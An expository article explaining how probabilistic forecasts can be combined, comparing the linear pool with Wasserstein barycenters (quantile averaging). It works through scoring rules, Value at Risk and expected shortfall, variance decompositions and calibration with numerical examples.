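# Combining Probabilistic Forecasts with Wasserstein Barycenters

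## What is a probabilistic forecast, and why combine several?

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability to every range of values an unknown quantity might take. The quantity could be next year's inflation, the number of flu patients hospitals will admit next week, or a bank's loss on its portfolio over the next ten days. Statisticians call such a forecast a predictive distribution. Different models, institutions or experts often produce several forecasts of the same quantity, but whoever has to act on them wants a single one. The standard method for combining them is the linear pool, which averages their probabilities. The Wasserstein barycenter is instead the distribution closest overall to the individual forecasts, where the distance between two distributions depends on how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one into the other.

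### One forecast, three descriptions

Suppose a forecaster thinks inflation next year will land between 0 and 1 percent with probability 0.2, between 1 and 2 percent with probability 0.5, and between 2 and 4 percent with probability 0.3. Within each band, the forecaster considers all values equally likely. Three different functions can each fully describe this forecast.

The density f(x) gives probability per unit of x. Here it is 0.2 on the first band, 0.5 on the second and 0.15 on the third, where a probability of 0.3 is spread over two percentage points. Probabilities are areas under the density, so the chance of inflation between 2 and 3 percent is 0.15 × 1 = 0.15.

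The cumulative distribution function F(x), or distribution function for short, gives the probability that the outcome is at most x. In the example, F(1) = 0.2, F(2) = 0.7, F(3) = 0.85 and F(4) = 1. The chance of inflation above 3 percent is 1 − F(3) = 0.15.

The quantile function Q(u) is the inverse of F. It takes a probability level u and returns the value that the outcome stays below with probability u. So Q(0.2) = 1, Q(0.85) = 3, and the median is Q(0.5) = 1.6. When F has jumps or flat stretches, the inverse needs a convention, and the usual one takes Q(u) to be the smallest x for which F(x) is at least u. This convention matters when computing a risk figure from a list of discrete losses.

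Forecasters publish forecasts in all of these forms and as prediction intervals, which are pairs of quantiles. The choice of form is harmless for a single forecast, but it matters when averaging several, because averaging quantiles can give a different answer from averaging probabilities, as Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Forecast combinations*.

### Reasons to combine

Wang and colleagues trace the practice of combining forecasts to Francis Galton, who found at an ox-judging competition in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses was very close to the animal's weight. The modern literature grew out of a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger. Wang and colleagues collect several explanations for why combining forecasts works.

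One reason to combine forecasts is that forecasters know different things. In principle, they should pool their knowledge and issue a single forecast from all of it. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, call this the theoretically optimal strategy but explain that it rarely happens because the data are too large to hand over, companies keep them confidential, or experts cannot say where their intuitions came from. Forecasters therefore usually share only their forecasts.

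A small example shows how large this loss can be. Suppose the outcome is A + B plus noise, where all three are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. One forecaster sees only A and the other sees only B. If A and B both equal 2, each forecaster issues a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 2. Because the two forecasts are identical, any kind of averaging returns the same distribution. Someone who had seen both A and B would have issued a normal distribution with mean 4 and variance 1. A combiner who knew how the outcome depends on A and B could work this out from the two forecasts, but one who only averages cannot.

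Another reason to combine forecasts is that every model is wrong somewhere. An economy can change abruptly, and models differ in how much accuracy they lose after such a break and how quickly they regain it. Combining models that adapt at different speeds leaves a forecast less exposed to any one break than relying on the model that happened to fit the last decade best.

Another reason to combine forecasts is the risk of picking the wrong one. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention faces this risk every winter, when it gathers weekly flu forecasts from about 30 academic and industry teams and merges them into one (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026, *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*). A combined forecast is not always the best, however. In *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, four combined forecasts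 of flu hospital admissions all ranked in the top half of the field over two seasons, but three individual models beat all four on the weighted interval score, which penalizes wide intervals and outcomes that fall outside them. The best single model scored 31.9 and the best combination 34.4, while several of the weaker models scored above 41. Using the best model alone would have been better, but for anyone who couldn't identify it in advance, combining gave decent protection against choosing a weak one.

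### What an average of point forecasts leaves out

Most early work on combining forecasts dealt with point forecasts, which are single numbers. If one forecaster expects 2 percent inflation and another expects 4, the average is 3, whether both are confident to within a tenth of a point or would not be surprised by an error of three points. Somebody setting aside money against a bad outcome needs to distinguish these cases.

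Evidence suggests that the gap between point forecasts is a poor measure of uncertainty. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) uses a survey in which each forecaster reports a full distribution, so the variance of the pooled forecast can be split into the average of the individual variances and the spread of the individual means. When inflation is at its target, the average individual variance makes up nine-tenths of the total, and point forecasts show only the remaining tenth.

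Disagreement between forecasters can even shrink while each forecaster's uncertainty rises. This happens in the theoretical model of *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) when the forecasters' information grows stale together, because their forecasts all drift back towards the same long-run mean.

### The linear pool

To keep the uncertainty, combine the distributions themselves. Give each candidate F_j a weight w_j, with no weight negative and all of them summing to one. The linear pool is

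F(x) = Σ w_j F_j(x).

The forecaster above put the chance of inflation at or below 2 percent at 0.7. If a second forecaster puts it at 0.3, the pool with equal weights gives 0.5, and the pool with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 gives 0.6. Pooling averages the densities with the same weights, but it does not average the quantile functions. Drawing an outcome from the pool is equivalent to drawing a candidate with probability equal to its weight, then drawing the outcome from that candidate. Statisticians call the pooled distribution a mixture.

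The linear pool, also called the linear opinion pool, goes back at least to a 1961 paper by Stone. Gneiting and Ranjan called it "the prevalent method" in 2011, and Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, still cite a 2019 survey as saying that most applications concentrate on it. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters publishes equally weighted pools of its members' histograms for inflation and GDP growth. A well-known fault of the linear pool is that it tends to be too wide when the candidates disagree about the centre.

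### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies at every level, so that outcomes fall below the stated 90 percent quantile nine times in ten and below the median half the time. The usual check is to compute the probability integral transform (PIT) of each outcome y, which is F(y), the probability its forecast gave to values at or below y. For continuous forecasts, calibration means that the PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch in the middle, the distributions were too wide, and if they pile up at both ends, the distributions were too narrow and too many outcomes fell in the tails.

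Sharpness is how concentrated a predictive distribution is, regardless of the outcome. The width of a central prediction interval measures sharpness.

Gneiting and Ranjan use an example that separates calibration from sharpness. A number μ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome then comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. A forecaster who sees μ issues a normal with mean μ and variance 1. A forecaster who knows only the long-run record issues a normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Both are calibrated, but the first forecaster's 90 percent interval is 3.3 units wide and the second's is 4.7. A third forecaster gets the sign of μ wrong and issues a normal with mean −μ and variance 1. This forecast is as sharp as the first, but its 90 percent intervals contain the outcome only about 54 percent of the time.

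So neither calibration nor sharpness is very useful alone. Most of this literature follows the maxim of maximising sharpness subject to calibration, which comes from a 2007 paper by Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery.

### Scoring a whole distribution

A scoring rule turns a predictive distribution and the observed outcome into one number. Here that number is a penalty, so lower is better, though some of the literature flips the sign. A badly chosen rule can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has probability 0.7, and the penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.42, while reporting certain rain gives only 0.30. With the squared distance, known as the Brier score, reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.21, while reporting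 certain rain still gives 0.30.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the distribution they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write S(P, Q) for the expected penalty for reporting P when outcomes follow Q. A rule is then proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every belief Q and every report P. Two strictly proper rules are the most widely used in practice.

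The log score is −log f(y), the negative logarithm of the density at the outcome, and it ignores the density everywhere else. In the running example, the forecaster's penalty is −log 0.5 = 0.69 if inflation turns out to be 1.5 percent and 1.90 if it is 3 percent. At 4.5 percent the penalty is infinite, as it is for any outcome to which the forecast gave zero density.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, looks at the whole distribution:

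CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

The term 1{y ≤ x} is 0 for x below the outcome y and 1 from y upwards. This is the distribution function of a forecaster who already knew the outcome, so the CRPS is the squared gap between the actual forecaster's distribution function and this perfect one, integrated over x. If inflation comes in at exactly 2 percent, the forecast in the running example scores 0.297. The score is in the units of the outcome, and for a point forecast it equals the absolute error, so a point forecast of 1.6 percent would have scored 0.4.

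There is a second form, which uses quantiles. Define the quantile loss at level u as

L_u(y, q) = u(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − u)(q − y) if y < q.

At u = 0.95 an outcome above the stated quantile costs nineteen times as much per unit as an outcome below it, and this imbalance makes the true 95 percent quantile the cheapest thing to report. Adding up the losses over all levels gives the CRPS again:

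CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫₀¹ L_u(y, Q(u)) du.

*Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Implicit Quantile Networks* (2021) credits this version to Laio and Tamea. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, use the same quantile loss as above but omit the factor of 2 from the formula. In the running example, the integral alone is 0.148, half of what the first form gives, so the factor is needed.

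Under a proper scoring rule, the true distribution gets the best average score in the long run. Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper rules can still rank two imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data. The CRPS is less sensitive to the tails than the log score, so a good CRPS is weak evidence that a forecast gives accurate probabilities for rare large losses.

### Value at Risk and expected shortfall

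Banks and insurers care about those rare large losses, and they summarise the tail of a loss distribution with two numbers. Count losses as positive, so that the trouble sits in the upper tail. Value at Risk (VaR) at level α is the quantile Q(α), the loss exceeded with probability at most 1 − α. Expected shortfall (ES) at level α is the average of the quantiles from α up to 1:

ES_α = (1 / (1 − α)) ∫ Q(u) du, with u running from α to 1.

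Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, give both definitions in this form, which also works for discrete losses. Here is a small case:

| Loss | Probability | F(loss) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

At level 0.95, VaR is 10, the smallest loss at which F reaches 0.95. ES is the average loss over the worst 5 percent of probability. The loss of 100 accounts for one percentage point of that and the loss of 50 for three. The remaining point comes from the loss of 10, which has a probability of 6 percent. So ES = (0.01 × 100 + 0.03 × 50 + 0.01 × 10) / 0.05 = 52.

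People often don't split the loss of 10. Averaging only the losses above VaR gives 62.5, and averaging those at or above VaR gives 31, because that group covers 10 percent of cases instead of 5. For continuous distributions, both averages equal ES. The names are also confusing, because Oestmann and Dickhaus use "conditional value-at-risk" only for the average of losses above VaR, while Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, define it so that it equals ES.

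*Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) describes VaR as the minimum loss in the worst 5 percent of cases and ES as the expected loss in those cases. If the largest loss in the table rises from 100 to 1,000, VaR stays at 10, while ES rises from 52 to 232.

VaR can also penalise diversification. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the textbook case of two independent bonds that each default with probability 3 percent, where a default costs 100. At the 95 percent level, each bond alone has a VaR of zero. A portfolio of both has a 5.9 percent chance of at least one default, so its VaR is 100. ES does not penalise diversification here, since each bond has an ES of 60 and the pair has an ES of about 102, less than the sum of 120.

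Regulators have acted on this argument. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international rules for bank capital, requires ES at the 97.5 percent level where earlier rules used VaR at 99 percent. The rules still use VaR at 99 percent for backtesting, which means checking past forecasts against the losses that followed. For a normal distribution, the two measures are nearly equal, with ES at 2.34 standard deviations above the mean and VaR at 2.33, so the change matters mostly for portfolios with fatter tails.

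## What is a Wasserstein barycenter of forecasts?

The weighted mean of a set of numbers is the number with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to them. A Wasserstein barycenter is the equivalent for distributions, where the distance between two distributions depends on how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other. For forecasts of a single quantity, the barycenter's quantile at each probability level is the weighted average of the candidates' quantiles at that level.

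### The cost of moving probability

Suppose inflation forecast A gives probability one half each to 1 and 3 percent, and forecast B gives one half each to 2 and 6 percent. If the probabilities are piles of sand, turning A into B means moving the sand at 1 and 3 to 2 and 6, which can be done in many ways. Each plan has a total, found by multiplying the amount of sand in each move by the square of the distance and adding the results. Moving 1 to 2 and 3 to 6 gives ½ × 1² + ½ × 3² = 5. Moving 1 to 6 and 3 to 2 gives ½ × 5² + ½ × 1² = 13. Splitting each pile evenly between the two destinations gives 9. The smallest possible total is 5, and its square root, about 2.24 percentage points, is the 2-Wasserstein distance between A and B.

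For two general distributions F and G, a transport plan is a coupling, which is a joint distribution for a pair (X, Y) in which X on its own follows F and Y on its own follows G. The probability that X is near 1 while Y is near 2 is the amount of mass that the plan moves from 1 to 2. The p-Wasserstein distance is

W_p(F, G) = (min E|X − Y|^p)^(1/p),

where the minimum runs over all couplings of F and G. W₂ charges for squared distance and needs distributions with finite variance. W₁ charges for plain distance and needs only finite means.

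In one variable, nobody has to search through the couplings. Take two starting points x₁ < x₂ and two destinations y₁ < y₂, and compare the plan that keeps the order with the plan that crosses over. Expanding the squares shows that crossing costs more by exactly 2(x₂ − x₁)(y₂ − y₁) per unit of mass. In the example that is 2 × 2 × 4 = 16, and with half a unit in each pile it accounts for the gap between 13 and 5. Since uncrossing a pair of moves never raises the cost, the cheapest plan keeps all the mass in order. It sends the mass at probability level u of F to probability level u of G. Therefore

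W₂(F, G)² = ∫₀¹ (Q_F(u) − Q_G(u))² du,

where Q_F and Q_G are the two quantile functions. Androulakis, Papayiannis and Yannacopoulos (2026), in *Barycentric model aggregation in the Wasserstein space of distributions*, write the same thing as the expected squared gap between the two quantiles at a random level. For A and B the gap is 1 on the lower half of the levels and 3 on the upper half, which gives 5 again.

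N(m, s²) denotes the normal distribution with mean m and variance s². The quantiles of N(0, 1) and N(4, 1) are 4 apart at every level, so the distance between them is 4. For N(0, 1) and N(40, 1), the distance is 40. More generally, the squared distance between two normals is the squared difference of their means plus the squared difference of their standard deviations.

The integrated squared difference, by contrast, compares densities point by point. It is 0.554 for the pair with means 0 and 4, and 0.564 for the pair with means 0 and 40. Once two distributions barely overlap, moving them further apart hardly changes this number. For this reason, Le Coz, Tantet and colleagues (2023), in *A barycenter-based approach for the multi-model ensembling of subseasonal forecasts*, call it a "vertical" distance and the Wasserstein distance a "horizontal" one.

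### From a distance to an average

Given candidates F₁, …, F_J and weights w_j, the barycenter is the distribution F that minimizes

Σ w_j W₂(F, F_j)².

In *Barycenters in the Wasserstein space*, Agueh and Carlier (2010) derived this definition from the one for points in ordinary space by replacing the squared Euclidean distance with the squared 2-Wasserstein distance. Statisticians call the minimizer of a sum of squared distances a Fréchet mean, whichever distance is used.

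For one variable, the minimizer has an explicit formula. Let Q be the quantile function of F and Q_j the quantile function of candidate F_j. Put the one-variable distance into the sum and bring the sum inside the integral:

Σ w_j W₂(F, F_j)² = ∫₀¹ Σ w_j (Q(u) − Q_j(u))² du.

Now fix a single level u. At that level the only thing left to choose is one number, Q(u). Let Q_B(u) = Σ w_j Q_j(u) be the weighted average of the candidates' quantiles. Because the weights sum to one, expanding the squares gives

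Σ w_j (Q(u) − Q_j(u))² = (Q(u) − Q_B(u))² + Σ w_j (Q_j(u) − Q_B(u))².

The last sum does not depend on Q, so the best choice is Q(u) = Q_B(u), and every other choice costs more.

There is one thing left to check. Numbers chosen separately at each level might not fit together into a quantile function, which can never fall as u rises. Here they do fit. If u < v, then Q_j(u) ≤ Q_j(v) for every candidate, and multiplying by non-negative weights and adding up preserves the inequality, as Androulakis and colleagues point out. The average also inherits finite variance and the convention about jumps from the candidates. So Q_B is the quantile function of a real distribution, and since it is already the best choice at every level, no other distribution can beat it:

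Q_B(u) = Σ w_j Q_j(u) for every u between 0 and 1.

If some weights are negative, the weighted average of the quantile functions may not be a quantile function. For example, forecasts that are uniform on 0 to 1 and uniform on 0 to 3 have quantile functions u and 3u. Weights of 2 and −1 sum to one, but they give 2u − 3u = −u, which falls as u rises, and a quantile function can never decrease.

The derivation also shows that the barycenter of one-variable forecasts is unique. With several variables, a barycenter still exists, but the usual guarantee of uniqueness requires at least one candidate to have a density, as *Multi-transport Distributional Regression* (2026) notes.

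For forecasts A and B with equal weights, the barycenter gives probability one half each to 1.5 and 4.5 percent. The linear pool gives probability one quarter each to 1, 2, 3 and 6 percent. Both have a mean of 3 percent. The two means are always equal because each is the weighted average of the candidates' means.

The one-variable case in Agueh and Carlier also gives a way to draw outcomes from the barycenter. The first step is to draw a value x from one candidate with a continuous distribution function, say F₁, and find its probability level u = F₁(x). The outcome is then the weighted average of x and the values at level u in the other candidates. It doesn't matter which candidate supplies the first draw, although this is generally true only in one variable. The barycenter can produce outcomes that all the candidates rule out, as it does here with 1.5 and 4.5 percent, whereas the linear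 pool can't because each of its draws comes from a single candidate.

### Normal forecasts and other families

Suppose one forecaster issues N(0, 1), another issues N(4, 1), and the weights are equal. Let z(u) be the quantile function of N(0, 1), so that z(0.95) is about 1.645. The other forecaster's quantile function is 4 + z(u). Averaging gives

Q_B(u) = ½ z(u) + ½ (4 + z(u)) = 2 + z(u),

which is the quantile function of N(2, 1). At the 95 percent level, for instance, the candidates' quantiles are 1.645 and 5.645, and the barycenter's is 3.645. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25 the barycenter would be N(1, 1).

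The barycenter assigns a 68 percent chance to an outcome between 1 and 3, although each forecaster gave it only about 16 percent. Placing the peak at 2 may be sensible if both forecasters are partly wrong about the centre, but it is a poor choice if one is right and the other is wrong.

The same calculation works for any location-scale family, meaning a set of distributions that differ only by a shift and a stretch. Each candidate then has a quantile function of the form m_j + s_j Q₀(u), where Q₀ is the quantile function of a common standard shape and s_j is positive. The average is

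Q_B(u) = Σ w_j m_j + (Σ w_j s_j) Q₀(u).

So the barycenter belongs to the same family, with the average location and the average scale. This holds for normal, logistic and uniform distributions, and for Student t distributions with the same degrees of freedom. For normals, the barycenter averages the standard deviations, not the variances. With equal weights, the barycenter of N(0, 1) and N(4, 9) has standard deviation (1 + 3)/2 = 2, so it is N(2, 4). Averaging the variances would have given a variance of 5.

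The barycenter of forecasts from the same named family can fall outside that family. Two lognormal loss forecasts have a lognormal barycenter if their logarithms have the same standard deviation, because the forecasts then differ only by a stretch. If the standard deviations of the logarithms differ, the barycenter is not lognormal, though its quantiles are just as easy to compute. *Consensus group decision making under model uncertainty* (2023) extends the rule to several variables for what it calls location-scatter families.

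### Taking medians instead

Squaring the distances makes the barycenter a kind of mean, and like other means it is sensitive to outliers. Replacing W₂² with W₁ in the sum gives a median instead. In one variable, the sum becomes

Σ w_j W₁(F, F_j) = ∫₀¹ Σ w_j |Q(u) − Q_j(u)| du.

We can again choose the best number Q(u) separately at each level u. If we raise Q(u) slightly, it moves away from every candidate quantile below it and closer to every one above it. This reduces the weighted sum of distances as long as more than half of the weight lies above Q(u). The best Q(u) is therefore a weighted median of the candidates' quantiles at that level, as *Wasserstein medians* (Carlier, Chenchene and Eichinger, 2023) proves.

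If a third forecaster in the example issues N(30, 1) and all three have equal weights, the barycenter is N(11.3, 1) and the median version is N(4, 1). If the third forecast changes to N(300, 1), the barycenter moves to N(101.3, 1) and the median version does not change. Carlier and colleagues prove that corrupted forecasts can move the median version arbitrarily far only if they hold at least half of the total weight. This protects against a broken model or a typing error. But a lone forecaster who correctly warns of a very large loss looks exactly like an outlier, so the median version discards that warning too.

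With two candidates weighted 0.51 and 0.49, the median version returns the heavier one rather than a compromise between them. If the weights are equal, the minimizer is not unique, because any number between the two quantiles is a median. Non-uniqueness arises only when some group of candidates has weights that sum to exactly one half, so an odd number of equally weighted candidates always gives a unique minimizer.

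Carlier and colleagues also show that taking the weighted median of the quantiles at every level gives the same distribution as taking the weighted median of the probabilities at every value, as long as the median is unique. Means do not have this property, but medians do because F_j(x) ≥ u exactly when Q_j(u) ≤ x, so counting the weight on one side of the median gives the same result either way.

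*Global sensitivity analysis and Wasserstein spaces* (2020) goes beyond the median by replacing the absolute difference with the quantile loss, which gives any chosen quantile of the candidates' quantiles. Someone combining forecasts of losses could choose a high quantile to favour the more pessimistic candidates at every probability level.

### The linear pool is a barycenter too

The linear pool also minimizes a weighted sum of squared distances, and the proof repeats the one above with probabilities in place of quantiles. Measure the squared distance between two distributions by the squared gap between their distribution functions, integrated over all values:

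D(F, G)² = ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx.

The sum to minimize is then ∫ Σ w_j (F(x) − F_j(x))² dx. At each x, the integrand is smallest when F(x) is the weighted average Σ w_j F_j(x), which is the linear pool. This average rises from 0 to 1, so it is a valid distribution function.

Le Coz and colleagues prove this for two forecasts. Cumings-Menon and Shin (2020) show in *Probability Forecast Combination via Entropy Regularized Wasserstein Distance* that using the squared difference between densities also leads to the linear pool. The linear pool and the barycenter are easiest to compare on a graph of the forecasts' distribution functions, with values on the horizontal axis and probabilities on the vertical. The linear pool averages the heights of the curves at each value, while the barycenter averages their horizontal positions at each height.

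For forecasts A and B with equal weights, the weighted sums come out as follows:

| Quantity in the weighted sum | Barycenter | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| Squared 2-Wasserstein distance | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 1-Wasserstein distance | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squared distance between distribution functions | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Each method is optimal under its own distance. They tie under W₁, where both are among the many medians of two equally weighted forecasts. This is because W₁ equals the area between the two distribution functions, which is the same whether it is sliced horizontally or vertically. If the gaps are squared, the total depends on the direction of the slices.

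So choosing how to pool forecasts amounts to choosing a distance, and the mathematics doesn't determine which one to use. Le Coz and colleagues say one can expect the linear pool to do well on the CRPS, because both use the same squared distance between distribution functions. This is a reasonable hunch, but it doesn't prove that the linear pool scores better, since the pool minimizes its distance to the candidate forecasts and the CRPS measures the distance to the outcome.

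### One method with two names

For a single variable, the Wasserstein barycenter and quantile averaging at every level are the same method, so they give the same forecast from the same candidates and weights. *Distributional synthetic controls* (2020), which uses the method to combine distributions from several comparison groups, calls the quantile-averaging formula "a well-known fact". If a study reports that one beat the other on a single variable, something else must have differed, such as the weights, the distance or a numerical approximation.

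Extremely heavy tails are a small exception. If one candidate's losses have infinite variance and another's do not, the sum that defines the barycenter is infinite for every F, so minimizing it does not single out a distribution. The averaged quantile function still exists, which makes quantile averaging the more general description.

The barycenter definition gives a reason for averaging quantiles, which can otherwise look like an arbitrary alternative to averaging probabilities. The quantile average is the best compromise between the forecasts under a distance with a clear meaning. However, a forecast that is close to the candidates is not necessarily close to the truth. In the earlier example of two forecasters who each see half of the information, the barycenter is at distance zero from both forecasts but still far from the best forecast.

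The barycenter definition also extends to several variables. A quantile function requires outcomes to be ordered from low to high, and pairs such as inflation and unemployment have no natural order. Couplings and distances do not need one, so the same definition applies. Cumings-Menon and Shin prefer the barycenter form for this reason, and because it can handle a mixture of continuous and discrete forecasts.

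### Where the idea came from

Averaging quantiles is about a century older than its description as a barycenter. In 1912 the biologist Stella Vincent used a very similar method to build learning curves in her study of white rats' behaviour. The psychologist Roger Ratcliff described the method and named it Vincentization in a 1979 paper on reaction times, where he needed to combine many people's response times into one group distribution.

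Statisticians took up the rule later. Genest (1992), in *Vincentization Revisited*, pointed out that it preserves the functional form of distributions that differ only in location and scale, and proposed a set of conditions that only this rule satisfies. The rule therefore had its own theoretical basis well before the work on barycenters.

In 1781, Gaspard Monge posed the problem of moving earth at the lowest cost, and in 1939 Leonid Kantorovich defined the Wasserstein distance in work on planning the transport of goods. Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, traces another line, from Paul Lévy's proposal for comparing probability laws through couplings to Maurice Fréchet's detailed study of it in a 1957 paper. Roland Dobrushin named the distance in 1970 after Leonid Vaseršteĭn, whose surname is usually given in its German spelling, Wasserstein.

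The Wasserstein average came later than the distance. In 1994 Knott and Smith suggested a way to construct the barycenter of any number of normal distributions, but they did not prove that a solution existed or was unique. In 1997 Robert McCann published a way to interpolate between two distributions along the optimal transport plan, and the points on that path are the barycenters of the two for different weights. Agueh and Carlier defined the barycenter for any number of distributions and proved that it exists and is unique in the normal case, in a preprint from 2010 and a journal article from 2011. Their work was not about forecasts, and they credited their interest to matching and pricing problems in mathematical economics. *Basic statistics for probabilistic symbolic variables* (2011) also derived the average quantile function as a Fréchet mean under the Wasserstein distance, for data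 sets in which each observation is itself a distribution.

Forecasters began using the barycenter later still. Le Coz and colleagues cite a 2018 application to wind speed by Papayiannis, Galanis and Yannacopoulos, and Cumings-Menon and Shin applied a modified version to US inflation in 2020. The one-variable method still appears in the literature under the older names quantile averaging, quantile aggregation and Vincentization.

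## How does it differ from a linear pool?

Given the same candidates and weights, the barycenter and the linear pool have the same mean. The linear pool has a larger variance unless the candidates are identical, and there is an exact formula for the difference. Most of the debate over which method to use is about whether the combined forecast should include that extra variance.

### The variance gap

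The variance of a distribution is the average of its squared quantiles over all probability levels, minus its squared mean. Let m be the mean that the two combined forecasts share. Every outcome drawn from the linear pool comes from one of the candidates, so its average square is the weighted average of theirs:

Var(linear pool) = Σ w_j ∫₀¹ Q_j(u)² du − m².

The barycenter has the single quantile function Q_B(u) = Σ w_j Q_j(u), so

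Var(barycenter) = ∫₀¹ Q_B(u)² du − m².

Subtracting removes m² and leaves Σ w_j Q_j(u)² − Q_B(u)² at each level. Because Q_B(u) is the weighted average of the Q_j(u), this equals Σ w_j (Q_j(u) − Q_B(u))². Integrating over u turns each term into a squared 2-Wasserstein distance:

Var(linear pool) − Var(barycenter) = Σ w_j W₂(F_j, barycenter)².

The right-hand side is the sum that the barycenter minimizes. For the inflation forecasts A and B, that sum was 1.25, which equals the difference between the linear pool's variance of 3.5 and the barycenter's variance of 2.25. For N(0, 1) and N(4, 1) with equal weights, the barycenter N(2, 1) is at distance 2 from each forecast, so the variances differ by 2² = 4. The linear pool has variance 5 and the barycenter has variance 1.

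The squared distance between two distributions is the squared difference of their means plus the squared distance that remains after shifting them to the same mean. So part of the gap comes from disagreement about the centre, and the rest from disagreement about spread and shape. The table shows both parts, with equal weights throughout.

| Candidates | Average variance | Variance of the means | Linear pool's variance | Barycenter's variance |
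|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) and N(4, 1) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| N(0, 1) and N(0, 9) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| N(0, 1) and N(4, 9) | 5 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| N(0, 1) and N(40, 1) | 1 | 400 | 401 | 1 |

The linear pool's variance is the average variance plus the variance of the means, a decomposition that *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024) credits to a 1987 paper by Zarnowitz and Lambros. Cooke (2022) proves in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* that the barycenter's variance is never more than the average variance. It does not depend on the variance of the means, so shifting the second forecaster's mean from 4 to 40 does not change it. The shift also leaves the width of the barycenter's 90 percent interval unchanged, because that width is exactly the average width of the forecasters' 90 percent intervals.

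The barycenter can even be narrower than every candidate. Cooke rescales a uniform variable and its tenth power to variance 1 each. Their barycenter has a variance of 0.83, and the 17 percent drop comes entirely from their difference in shape.

In *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, a review of pooling methods for epidemic forecasts, Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) give the barycenter's variance within a location-scale family as the average of the candidates' variances. This formula is true only if the candidates have equal spread. Their own illustration correctly averages the standard deviations instead.

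### Peaks and shapes

The linear pool of N(0, 1) and N(4, 1) has two peaks, close to 0 and 4, where its density is about 0.20. Its density falls to 0.05 at 2, halfway between them. The barycenter has its only peak at 2, with a density of 0.40.

A linear pool of two normal candidates with equal weights and equal standard deviations has two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. For example, the pool of N(0, 1) and N(1, 1) has a single peak at 0.5. Cumings-Menon and Shin expect two peaks whenever the means of two normal candidates differ, which is too strong.

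Pooling can also reverse a skew. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* describes two forecasters who both think a surprise on the high side is more likely to be large, so both distributions are skewed to the right. If they disagree about the centre, the average of their histograms can be skewed to the left. The barycenter can't reverse the skew when the forecasts belong to one location-scale family, because it has the same shape as the forecasts.

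The best-known argument for averaging quantiles is based on both sharpness and shape. In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) prove that the quantile average is sharper than the linear pool. They add that its shape can make it the better forecast even when the linear pool is already overconfident, meaning too narrow, and even though the quantile average is then narrower still.

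The barycenter can score better than the linear pool even when its variance is further from the truth. Suppose the candidates are N(0, 1) and N(0, 9), equally weighted, and outcomes follow N(0, 6). The linear pool has variance 5, so it is too narrow, and the barycenter, N(0, 4), is narrower still. But the barycenter is normal, like the true distribution, while the linear pool has a sharp peak from one candidate and long tails from the other. The expected CRPS is 1.395 for the barycenter and 1.406 for the linear pool, against 1.382 for the true distribution. The barycenter's advantage is under one percent, and it depends on the true distribution having the same shape as the candidates.

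### Why a pool of calibrated forecasts is too wide

Suppose it rains on half of all days. One forecaster always gives rain a probability of 50 percent. A second always knows whether it will rain, and gives 0 or 100 percent accordingly. Both are calibrated. Their equally weighted linear pool gives 25 percent on dry days and 75 percent on rainy days, so it is underconfident.

Ranjan and Gneiting showed in *Combining probability forecasts* (2010) that this problem is general. Any weighted average of distinct, calibrated probabilities for an event is uncalibrated and lacks sharpness if at least two of the forecasts have positive weight. Gneiting and Ranjan then proved a version for whole distributions using the PIT, the probability that a forecast gave to values at or below the outcome.

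Gneiting and Ranjan's proof starts from the PIT of the linear pool at the outcome y, which is Σ w_j F_j(y), the weighted average of the candidates' PITs. A calibrated candidate's PIT is uniform between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12. Averaging variables with the same variance gives a smaller variance unless they are perfectly correlated, and the PITs of calibrated forecasts are perfectly correlated only if the forecasts are identical. So the pool's PIT has a variance below 1/12. Its values bunch in the middle, which means the forecast is too wide, or underconfident. Hora had already proved in 2004 that a pool of two distinct calibrated density forecasts is uncalibrated, but Gneiting and Ranjan's theorem also gives the direction of the error and covers any number of candidates.

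In an earlier version of their paper, Gneiting and Ranjan also show that if each forecaster makes ideal use of some body of information, whatever that information is, a linear pool with positive weights on distinct forecasts can never be the ideal forecast for someone who has seen them all. They attach little practical importance to this because real forecasts are hardly ever ideal.

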